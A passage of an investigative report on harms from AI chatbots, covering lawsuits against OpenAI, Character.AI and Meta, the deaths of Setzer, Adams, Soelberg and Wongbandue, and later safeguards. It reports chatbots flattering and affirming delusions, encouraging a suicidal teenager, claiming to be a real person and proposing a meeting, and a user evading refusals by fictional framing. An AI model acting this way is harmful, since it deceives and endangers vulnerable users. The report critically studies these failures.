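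After he wrote that a talk with his mother had grounded him, ChatGPT replied that she had looked at him as if he were still 12. On 21 and 22 May he sent it 1,460 messages, compared with 10 to 20 a day at the start of the year. His mother took him to hospital on 26 May. By the end of August he had spent a total of 63 days in psychiatric care, and one psychiatrist had diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

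That is a doctor's opinion, as reported by the plaintiff's lawyers, but it deserves some weight. The main alternative is that Irwin was already becoming manic. Mania can cause grandiose ideas, little sleep and frequent messaging, so his heavy use of ChatGPT would then have been partly a symptom. If his family noticed lost sleep or racing speech before ChatGPT began praising his theories, the case against the chatbot would be weaker.

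Chatbots more plausibly worsen delusions than create them from nothing. Mehta and colleagues point out that many healthy people hold delusional ideas, which become a clinical problem mainly when the person is preoccupied, distressed and certain. A chatbot that is available all night and always agrees could easily increase preoccupation and certainty. This would be a serious harm even if the original idea came from the user.

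Both men's crises came in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn its most flattering update. If their accounts are accurate, the version it restored could still sustain a delusional spiral for weeks.

### The deaths of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

In the gravest case, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in early August 2025, according to police statements reported by Collins and colleagues. Adams, who shared a home with her son in Greenwich, Connecticut, had never used the chatbot.

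Hagens Berman, the law firm suing OpenAI on behalf of Soelberg's estate, says that his mental health began to decline in 2018 and that he had shown suicidal behaviour. Its lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of creating a delusional world and describes him as "more than ready to believe" in it. The dispute is therefore about what ChatGPT added to an existing illness.

Soelberg posted several hours of videos of his ChatGPT conversations on YouTube. In them, ChatGPT told him that he was not mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him and said he had a divine purpose. Collins and colleagues also report that it affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents.

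In one exchange quoted by Hagens Berman, Soelberg wrote that he had kept resisting ChatGPT's claims that he was a genius. ChatGPT praised his humility, then described him as the one person in a thousand who would notice a hidden design that others missed. If the extract fairly represents the exchange, ChatGPT was pressing a grandiose idea on a man who had tried to reject it.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the killing, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports on a separate federal case over Soelberg's suicide. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT turned him against his mother and never suggested that he speak to a mental health professional. In a statement, OpenAI called the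 situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings. The statement did not address the merits of the allegations, but said the company was still training ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

The man's public chats contain no discussion of killing himself or his mother, and the estate says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. If the unreleased chats are similar, a classifier looking for threats or self-harm might have found nothing to flag. The danger came from the chatbot agreeing with a paranoid man that the person he lived with was his enemy. This is delusional reinforcement, and it needs its own safeguard.

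### Longer conversations and what companies intended

The chat-log study bears on commercial pressure mainly through its findings about the length of conversations. Moore and colleagues estimated how many messages remained in a conversation after each kind of message:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed)

Here e^β₁ is the ratio between the expected remaining length of a conversation with the code and without it. The ratio was more than 2 for romantic messages from either side. Conversations also lasted longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, apparently by more than half. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

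A chatbot that declares its love may well keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also start the romance themselves. The calculation also doesn't compare conversations by the same user, so some of the difference in length may reflect the habits of the few heavy users who account for most of the romantic messages.

Even if these replies prolong conversations, a company may not have planned that. Moore said in Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) that developers had probably never intended or imagined some of these uses. But choosing between versions partly by how often users return, as OpenAI did in April 2025, can still encourage such replies.

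In one reply that Brooks quotes, sent within a week of his first questions about his theory, ChatGPT recommended a paid subscription that would let them work "almost like lab partners". He bought the subscription. The exchange shows that the chatbot sold him a subscription on the basis of a false discovery, but not that OpenAI trained it to do so. Proof of intent would have to come from the company's test results and launch discussions.

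## Character.AI: a companion product released without a large company's restraint

Character.AI offers little besides companionship, whereas people used ChatGPT for many things and only some found a companion there. Character.AI's users talk to "characters", chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals, and can create their own. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) alleges that the defendants knowingly released a product that was dangerous to children. The company settled before any court had decided whether that was true.

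### Leaving Google

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer built a chatbot called Meena at Google. Shazeer predicted in a memo that it could replace Google's search engine and earn trillions of dollars. Google's executives refused to release it over safety and fairness concerns, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. The two men left in 2021 and launched Character.AI in September 2022.

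Shazeer gave a different reason for the refusal in a September 2023 interview with a16z, the venture capital firm that had led the start-up's main funding round. He said there was "just too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", so they had decided to found a start-up and "maximally accelerate". Garcia's complaint places these remarks before he left Google, but he made them almost two years afterwards, so they are his later recollection of his 2021 plans rather than a record from the time.

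A company can hold back a launch to protect users or to protect its brand. A company that fears embarrassment will worry about replies that end up in the newspapers, and may never look for private conversations that go wrong over several months. Google's later conduct suggests that its brand mattered a good deal. It supplied computing power to Character.AI in 2023 and licensed the start-up's technology a year later.

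Three other statements by Shazeer, all quoted in the complaint, give a sense of his priorities:

- **October 2022:** He told the Washington Post that he loved presenting language models "in a very raw form".
- **May 2023:** He told Bloomberg that the company had wanted to reach customers "as quickly as possible and let people figure out what it's good for".
- **August 2023:** He said on a podcast that the company often heard from customers who were talking to a video game character "who is now my new therapist".

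These statements show that he valued speed and that, six months before Setzer's death, he knew some people were using the characters for therapy. They do not show what the company tested before launch or whether anyone there objected.

The best evidence that the founders knew about the risk of attachment is an earlier Google paper on LaMDA, Meena's successor, which Shazeer and De Freitas co-wrote. The paper warned that people tend to treat human-like systems as human "even when explicitly aware that they are not". The passage does not mention children or suicide, but it describes the tendency that a companion product depends on.

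### How the app earned users and money

According to Futurism, investors valued Character Technologies at $1 billion by March 2023, although it had no revenue. Most people used the app for free, and a premium version cost $9.99 a month. Garcia's lawyers put the running costs at $30 million a month and the number of subscribers at about 139,000. If both figures are right, subscriptions brought in about $1.4 million a month, less than 5% of the costs.

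Free users' long chats were also valuable as training data. The complaint describes a "closed-loop strategy" in which the company trained its own model, ran its characters on it and used people's conversations to train the model further. In written testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) said that for such companies children's emotional dependence "means market dominance". She was suing the company at the time, and no internal document has yet shown that its staff set out to make children dependent. But a start-up that needs growth before profit has an obvious reason to delay an age check that would turn users away.

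Investors profited from the company's technology, although its subscriptions never paid off. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire both founders. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that 30 of about 130 employees went with them, and that investors received $88 a share, roughly two and a half times the price in the previous funding round. Character Technologies stopped building its own models and turned to open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1.

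The complaint alleges, "on information and belief", that the founders left Google to get around its safety rules and that Google understood this. Google replied in court that it had not made or distributed the app and had only invested in the company and provided services to it. Google ended up with the technology through the deal, after a smaller company had taken the risk of releasing it, but this does not prove the alleged plan.

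### The death of Sewell Setzer III

According to the complaint, Setzer began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. By early summer he had become withdrawn, and he later left his school's junior basketball team. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially one named after Daenerys Targaryen, and many of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Late in 2023 he started paying for the premium version with money meant for snacks.

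His parents took him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December and diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and advised him to spend less time on social media.

Garcia alleges that after her son told the Daenerys character about suicidal thoughts, it kept returning to the subject. It asked whether he had a plan, as a crisis counsellor might, but when he mentioned a doubt, it told him that was no reason to hold back.

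On 23 February 2024, after trouble at school, his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and told the character that he would come home to her. The character urged him to come, and he died moments later.

Character Technologies argued in court that it owed Setzer no legal duty because it had no special relationship with him, and that the characters' words were protected speech. It never had to respond to the chat extracts at a trial. The complaint acknowledges that his mother's lawyers could not always tell what the chatbot had originally written, because users could edit a character's replies and some of Setzer's chats are labeled "edited".

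The extracts are strong evidence that the safeguards failed, but weaker evidence that the app caused his illness. His decline began soon after he started using it, which is consistent with Garcia's account, but also with a boy becoming depressed for other reasons and finding comfort in a fictional world. Either way, the characters were talking to a vulnerable user who, according to the complaint, had mentioned his age in his chats.

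The safeguards changed considerably after his death. The middle column of this table relies on Garcia's allegations.

| Safeguard | While Setzer used the app | Later |
|---|---|---|
| App-store age rating | 12+ | 17+ from about July 2024 |
| Check on age | None beyond the birth date a user typed | Age-estimation software, announced October 2025 |
| Sexual chat with minors | Available to him at 14 | New blocks from October 2024 |
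| Daily time limit for minors | None | Two hours, then a full end to open-ended chat in November 2025 |

The app also displayed a notice in small type that everything characters say is made up. The company introduced the blocks on sexual chat on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. The timing suggests that legal pressure sped up the change, though the company must have prepared it earlier.

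### Telling fiction from disclosure

Adam Raine got past ChatGPT's refusal by claiming he was building a character. Character.AI users don't need that excuse because fiction is the platform's normal use. Common Sense Media, a US group that assesses media and technology for families, accepts that role-play and story-writing on the platform can stimulate the imagination but recommends that nobody under 18 use it. Users can also adopt a "persona", as Setzer did when he called himself Daenero, and the system then has to determine whether "I" refers to the boy or to the prince he is playing.

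His final messages show how hard this can be. A promise to come home does not mention self-harm and is an ordinary line in a fantasy romance. Only his earlier talk of suicide gave it a different meaning. A classifier that scored each message separately would probably have missed it, as one appears to have missed the photograph that Raine sent on his last night.

Fiction also produces more false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of real disclosures but also flags 10% of fictional ones. On a general assistant, perhaps 250 of every 1,000 conversations about suicide are real disclosures. The classifier flags 225 of these and 75 stories, so three flags in four are correct. On a role-play app, perhaps only 10 in 1,000 are real. The same classifier then flags 9 real disclosures and 99 stories, and only one flag in twelve is correct. (The proportions are invented.)

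Every false alarm from the classifier interrupts the story the user came for, so a company that sells stories has a commercial reason to make its classifier less sensitive. It is not publicly known whether Character Technologies did so.

A character could drop its role whenever a young user brings up suicide, without trying to tell fiction from real distress, even if most of the interruptions are unnecessary. This is harder to justify for adults, who may have good reasons for dark fiction. Shazeer told the Washington Post that someone training a therapist would want "a bot that acts suicidal". A self-harm safeguard on such an app therefore depends partly on knowing the user's age.

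The safeguard also cannot depend on the instructions users write for their characters. Garcia's lawyers created a character described as never kissing anyone, but it kissed the tester after a few exchanges. Another, instructed never to swear, listed swear words on request. The lawyers tested the app for only about two hours and chose which results to present, but the tests are simple enough for anyone to repeat.

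### The ruling of May 2025

On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case, and a judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In the *Order* (2025), she therefore ruled on which claims the law permits and made no findings about what happened to Setzer.

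The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole lawsuit because users have a right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media, but had not explained which similarities mattered. Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to an AI system.

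The case ended before Conway had to decide whether chatbot output is protected speech. The company had a serious argument to develop that it is, because the Supreme Court has protected video games on the grounds that they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot, and a role-play chat has all of these.

Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. Under Florida law the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, but courts do not generally count words and ideas as products. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for claims that arose from the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia could therefore pursue product liability claims over the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of reporting tools and the characters' human mannerisms, such as saying "Uhm".

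This distinction may be hard to maintain, because the same training produces a character's mannerisms and its opinions. But under it, lawsuits about missing safeguards have a better chance than lawsuits about particular sentences. Lawsuits about safeguards are also more relevant to commercial pressure, since a company decides whether to build an age check but does not choose each reply.

Conway also found that the defendants owed a duty of care if, as Garcia alleged, they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She let claims against Google proceed and dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The ruling does not bind other courts, which face the same questions in the cases against OpenAI.

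### Ending open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character Technologies announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Until then they could chat for two hours a day, a limit that would fall over the following weeks. Minors could still use other features, including Stories, generate images and read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, called the change "a bold step forward".

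Meetali Jain, a lawyer for the families, replied that age limits should have been part of the original release. In *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, she told Bloomberg Law that the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives" behind the design and leaves out susceptible adults. The cases of Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Stein-Erik Soelberg, who were all adults, support her second point.

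For minors, the ban has an advantage over a better classifier because the company has to work out only the user's age, not whether a message is fiction. The company said it would do this by combining its own model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. At first it judged age partly by the kind of character a user chose, so a teenager who preferred characters popular with adults could easily pass for an adult.

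State attorneys general, citing company records, count more than 21.6 million US accounts created by March 2025, including about 2.1 million whose users gave an age under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), which summarises their court notice, reports that the attorneys general believe the company misclassified many other minors as adults. If 30% of the accounts belonged to minors, the software would have to find about 4.4 million more. Even if it found 80% of them, nearly 900,000 would keep access to open-ended chat. Many accounts are probably inactive, so fewer children would be affected.

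The independent checks are thin:

- Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* describes a test from before the ban. Journalists could not reach certain characters from accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17, but could reach all of them from an adult account, and the site pointed out that a child can simply give a false age.
- Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, stated in an undated guide that the app had no age verification. The guide describes the ban as still in preparation, so it says little about the later system.
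- Gadget Review's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* found that youth accounts could still open disturbing scene descriptions and generate images after the ban. It is a small outlet, but its finding concerns features that the company had deliberately left open.
- The attorneys general told a court in October 2026 that the ban covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it and that it does not extend to Stories.

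None of these checks measures how many minors can still use open-ended chat. A proper test would recruit teenagers of known age, with their parents' consent, and count how many the software blocked. The ban appears to have removed the feature for children who give their real age. There is no good evidence on whether it reduced self-harm, or on how many children lied about their age or moved to another chatbot.

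### Settlement, state action and bankruptcy

Garcia's case ended in January 2026, when she settled with the company and its founders. Conway confirmed the dismissal on 7 January, and the parties released few details, according to Legal Newsline. A settlement is not an admission or a finding of liability. It also meant that no trial would bring out Character Technologies' internal emails about safety, which might have shown whether anyone had proposed an age check before 2024.

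Kentucky sued the next day. Its complaint accuses the company and its founders of marketing the app as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual and self-harm content, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). The complaint also alleges that some characters imitated figures from *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action alleging that one character had posed as a licensed doctor. Several other states had been negotiating safety terms with the company but could not reach an agreement.

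On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. It told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). In its public statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said that keeping the community safe remained "a top priority". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without the legal costs. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that protecting children ruined the company. It fits better with the earlier figures, which show that running the characters had always cost far more than subscribers paid.

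The sale created a new risk for vulnerable users because their conversations were among the assets. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, objected that these included children's chats about self-harm and suicide, and that the buyer would not have to delete them on request (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). When consumer groups had tested the app, a therapist character promised to keep everything "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

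The states asked that any buyer accept nine conditions, including age checks, limits on minors' open-ended chat and crisis safeguards. A draft sale contract left out all nine, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). In December a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid worth just over $32 million, about 3% of the 2023 valuation. Character Technologies said the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

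A Delaware court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). The buyer could reverse the ban on open-ended chat unless the court or a new law makes it binding, and would have a financial reason to do so if the app had lost many users because of the ban.

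## Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots could say

Meta released chatbots that flirted with users even though it is one of the largest companies in the world. Noam Shazeer had left Google because he thought such companies feared for their brands too much to launch anything fun. On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) disclosed Meta's written rules for its chatbots, which permitted romantic conversations with children. While OpenAI had launched its flattering update without testing it for sycophancy, several departments at Meta had reviewed and approved these rules.

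### What the standards allowed

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", runs to more than 200 pages. Meta's staff and contractors used it when building and training Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and other chatbots on its platforms. These products were open to anyone aged 13 or over.

Meta's standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters story carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Chatbots could comment on a child's attractiveness, and the examples marked acceptable included an admiring remark to a shirtless eight-year-old. They could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that the sample replies for romantic role-play with a minor included descriptions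 of physical intimacy.

The rules also allowed chatbots to give false information. A chatbot could tell someone that healing crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". It could not give definitive medical advice in phrases such as "I recommend", but a frightened patient might not distinguish a claim about typical treatment from a recommendation.

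According to the document, permitted replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", but a rule that only permits a reply can still affect a model's behaviour. Suppose the main reward signal in training follows the written rules, and the rules treat a flirtatious reply and a friendly one as equally acceptable. That signal then scores both replies equally, so even a small reward for user approval will favour whichever one users like more. How Meta weighted its training signals is not public, so this example shows only how a permissive rule could lead a model to give a permitted reply regularly.

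### How the rules passed review

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved the standards, according to the document, which Meta confirmed was authentic. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the examples involving children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company should never have allowed such conversations. Meta had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Stone said Meta's policies prohibited sexual role-play between adults and minors, but he admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the new version.

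The document set a separate limit for children under 13. It also had separate entries for three sexualised requests for pictures of Taylor Swift, and suggested answering one with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Given that level of detail, its writers had probably thought about what they wrote about children, though a busy reviewer could still miss a bad example in a document of that length. Either several departments approved the rules without noticing that they contradicted company policy, as Stone's account implies, or they knowingly accepted the risk. Drafts and reviewers' comments could show which, but Meta has not released them.

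Officials outside Meta had also warned the company. Senator Edward Markey's office wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about AI chatbots in September 2023. In May 2025 a coalition of 28 state attorneys general wrote to the company about reports that Meta AI exposed children to sexually explicit content, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Demands Meta Halt AI Role-Playing Feature* (2025). The passages stayed in the standards until a journalist asked about them three months later.

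Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform producing troubling material is different from a platform letting a user post it. She said the law was not yet settled but that "morally, ethically and technically, it's clearly a different question". Meta had years of experience moderating what users post, but a chatbot's flirtation with a teenager is Meta's own output, so the company has more control over it and less excuse for it.

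### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue was a retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. He had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025, when he was 76, he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Apart from his family, his social life was mainly on Facebook.

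Wongbandue came across "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger. Users create most of the characters on Meta's platforms, but Meta made this one, as a variant of a 2023 character based on the model Kendall Jenner. His family gave Horwitz the full transcript, only about a thousand words long. Wongbandue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing error. The chatbot's replies soon became flirtatious, although he never asked for romantic role-play. He told it in garbled messages that he had had a stroke and was confused, and that he liked her.

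The chatbot said it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love". He suggested waiting until they had met, and it offered to visit him that weekend. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

On 25 March he packed a suitcase. His wife hid his phone, his daughter tried to talk him out of going, and the police said they could not stop him. He set off that evening to catch a train, fell near a car park in New Brunswick and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March, after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people. It said only that the character was not Jenner and did not claim to be her.

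The chatbot's role is easier to establish in Wongbandue's death than in most of the others. He left home to catch a train because the chatbot had told him that a woman was waiting for him, and he believed it. Nobody at Meta could have predicted the accident in detail, and his confusion may have contributed to the fall. But Meta could have foreseen that some people would believe a chatbot that claimed to be human, and that they would often be those least able to look after themselves.

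The transcript shows where a safeguard could have stopped the exchange:

| Safeguard | Meta's rules | Wongbandue's chat |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the messages come from an AI | Shown at the start of a chat | The chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen |
| Ban on claiming to be a real person | None | The chatbot said it was real |
| Ban on proposing to meet | None | It offered to visit him, then gave him an address |
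| Limit on romance with adults | Romantic role-play allowed | It declared its love without being asked to |

The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the character's name, but the name had a blue tick beside it, which Meta says marks a profile as authentic. Someone with dementia could hardly be expected to know which of the two to trust.

A ban on claiming to be human would probably have helped the most, because Wongbandue had doubts and asked whether the chatbot was real. His daughter, Julie, thinks he would probably have been deterred if it had not said it was. New York has since adopted a weaker rule that requires chatbots to tell users they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Wongbandue had a notice at the start, and a thousand-word chat might well have ended before the next one was due.

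After Reuters asked about the rules, Meta removed the provisions about children but kept those that allowed its chatbots to give false information and engage in romantic role-play with adults.

### Demands for less caution

Current and former employees who worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more. Two of them described meetings in 2024 in which Zuckerberg scolded product managers for being too cautious in rolling out digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this. Zuckerberg has said publicly that most people have fewer friends than they would like, which would make the potential market for digital companions very large.

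Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that the best way to keep people using a product is to exploit their desire "to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed". She saw the same incentive in social media, where more use brings more advertising revenue. Lee left Meta in 2023, before the meetings the employees described, so her remarks explain the business incentive but are not evidence about those decisions.

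More evidence came from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, which the state had filed in December 2023, mainly over adults harassing minors on the company's platforms. In January 2026 the court made public a set of internal messages about AI companions. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), the documents say that Zuckerberg approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The Western Journal, a partisan site, repeats several of the messages that Reuters quoted:

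- **January 2024:** Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created romantic AIs under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of global safety, also wanted to stop adults from creating such characters, because "it sexualizes minors".
- **February 2024:** A meeting summary said Zuckerberg wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.
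- **March 2024:** An employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" that would turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also warned that sexual conversations could become the main way teenagers used the companions and could provoke a public backlash, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*. Stone replied that New Mexico had selected documents to give a misleading picture of how Meta made decisions.

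Stone has a point about some of the exhibits. Sinha and Davis were objecting to adults having romantic chats with characters who were supposed to be children, which is a different problem from real children chatting with romantic characters. According to the February summary, Zuckerberg also wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers. He wrote none of the disclosed messages, so they show only what his colleagues said he wanted, and people in large companies sometimes use the chief executive's name to win an argument.

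But the meeting summary, the March emails and the two employees who spoke to Reuters all describe him as pushing for fewer restrictions. This is good evidence that the pressure came from the top of the company, and that staff responsible for child safety had objected in writing. The evidence of a commercial motive is thinner. "Boring" sounds like a complaint about a product people won't use, but the February summary gives his reason as "choice and non-censorship", which could be a sincere principle. The exhibits also do not connect his views to the passage about romantic conversations with children, so they do not show that he wanted it or knew about it.

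### The New Mexico verdict and the national settlement

In March 2026, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty was $375 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Both decisions concerned the platforms as a whole, so neither is a finding that a chatbot harmed a particular child.

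The judge's order requires Meta to prevent its chatbots from having sexual interactions with minors, according to Street Grace's *State Court Rules that Meta Exposed Children to Sexual Exploitation*. However, Huamani and Schuettler (2026) note in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the order applies only in New Mexico, sets no deadline, and faces a planned appeal by Meta. The order also depends on Meta knowing which users are minors. Federal privacy law limits the data companies can collect from children under 13, so the judge told Meta to improve its software for estimating age.

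Later that month Meta settled a separate lawsuit in which more than 50 attorneys general accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced the deal on 26 August, subject to court approval. Other accounts valued it at up to $18 billion. For users under 18, the terms include a default limit of two hours a day, a block between midnight and 6 a.m. and stronger age checks. An independent auditor will monitor compliance for five years.

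The settlement apparently contains no specific rule on romantic chatbots. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, said he had hoped it would include the "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors" that his state had won. Torrez had an interest in presenting his own result as the better one, but his claim was specific and concerned a public document, so Meta could easily have corrected it. The two-hour daily limit may reduce the time teenagers spend with chatbots inside Facebook and Instagram, but it would not restrict what the chatbots say.

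States may still be able to sue Meta over its chatbots. The settlement preserves claims from investigations named in a letter by Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. The letter is not attached to the judgment, so it is unclear whether any of those claims concern chatbots. On the day of the settlement, Weiser said that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

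### Safeguards since the disclosure

Meta made its biggest change for teenagers in January 2026, when it suspended their access to AI characters. It said the pause would last until it had a new version with parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. It also said that parents could already see whether their teenagers had been chatting with AIs on Instagram, and that it had announced further controls the previous October. Staff had asked for parental controls almost two years before the pause, which came about a week before the New Mexico messages became public.

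A full suspension, like Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, is easier to enforce than a rule about which romantic replies go too far, but it still misses teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults. Meta's statement mentioned only AI characters, whereas the 2025 standards also covered Meta AI, its general assistant, so the pause does not settle what that assistant may say to a 14-year-old.

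The best outside check on how Meta's chatbots treated adults is informal. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta characters. The characters routinely offered themselves as love interests unless he firmly rejected them, often suggested meeting in person and assured him that they were real. Big sis Billie invited him to an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan. Meta later revised its standards but said they still allowed romantic role-play with adults.

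The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of the sexually suggestive characters resembled children. These reports show that the failures happened, but not how often. To measure the rate, testers would need accounts registered to teenagers of different ages and a fixed set of opening messages, and would have to continue each conversation long enough for a character to turn romantic. They would also need many conversations, because even if 100 produced no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would affect many children on platforms of Meta's size.

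## Replacing GPT-4o: safety changes and the pull of user demand

Meta and Character.AI made their largest changes for minors. OpenAI also had to deal with adults who were attached to GPT-4o and did not want its safer replacement. The company withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it for paying customers within days and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. During those six months, OpenAI added safeguards for vulnerable users while its managers looked for ways to make ChatGPT more popular.

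### Withdrawal and return in August 2025

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, replacing GPT-4o after 451 days. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Willison pointed out that consumer accounts lost the older models without notice as soon as they received GPT-5.

Users protested on Reddit and under the hashtag #keep4o on X. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one user who said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". According to VentureBeat, GPT-4o was back in the menu by 12 August for all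 paying customers, whose plans started at $20 a month, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

*OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to departing customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Both explanations may be true, but the terms of the return fit the commercial one better. People who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support but could not afford $20 a month lost it for good, while paying customers in the same position kept a model that OpenAI itself considered worse on emotional reliance.

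### Routing, break reminders and parental controls

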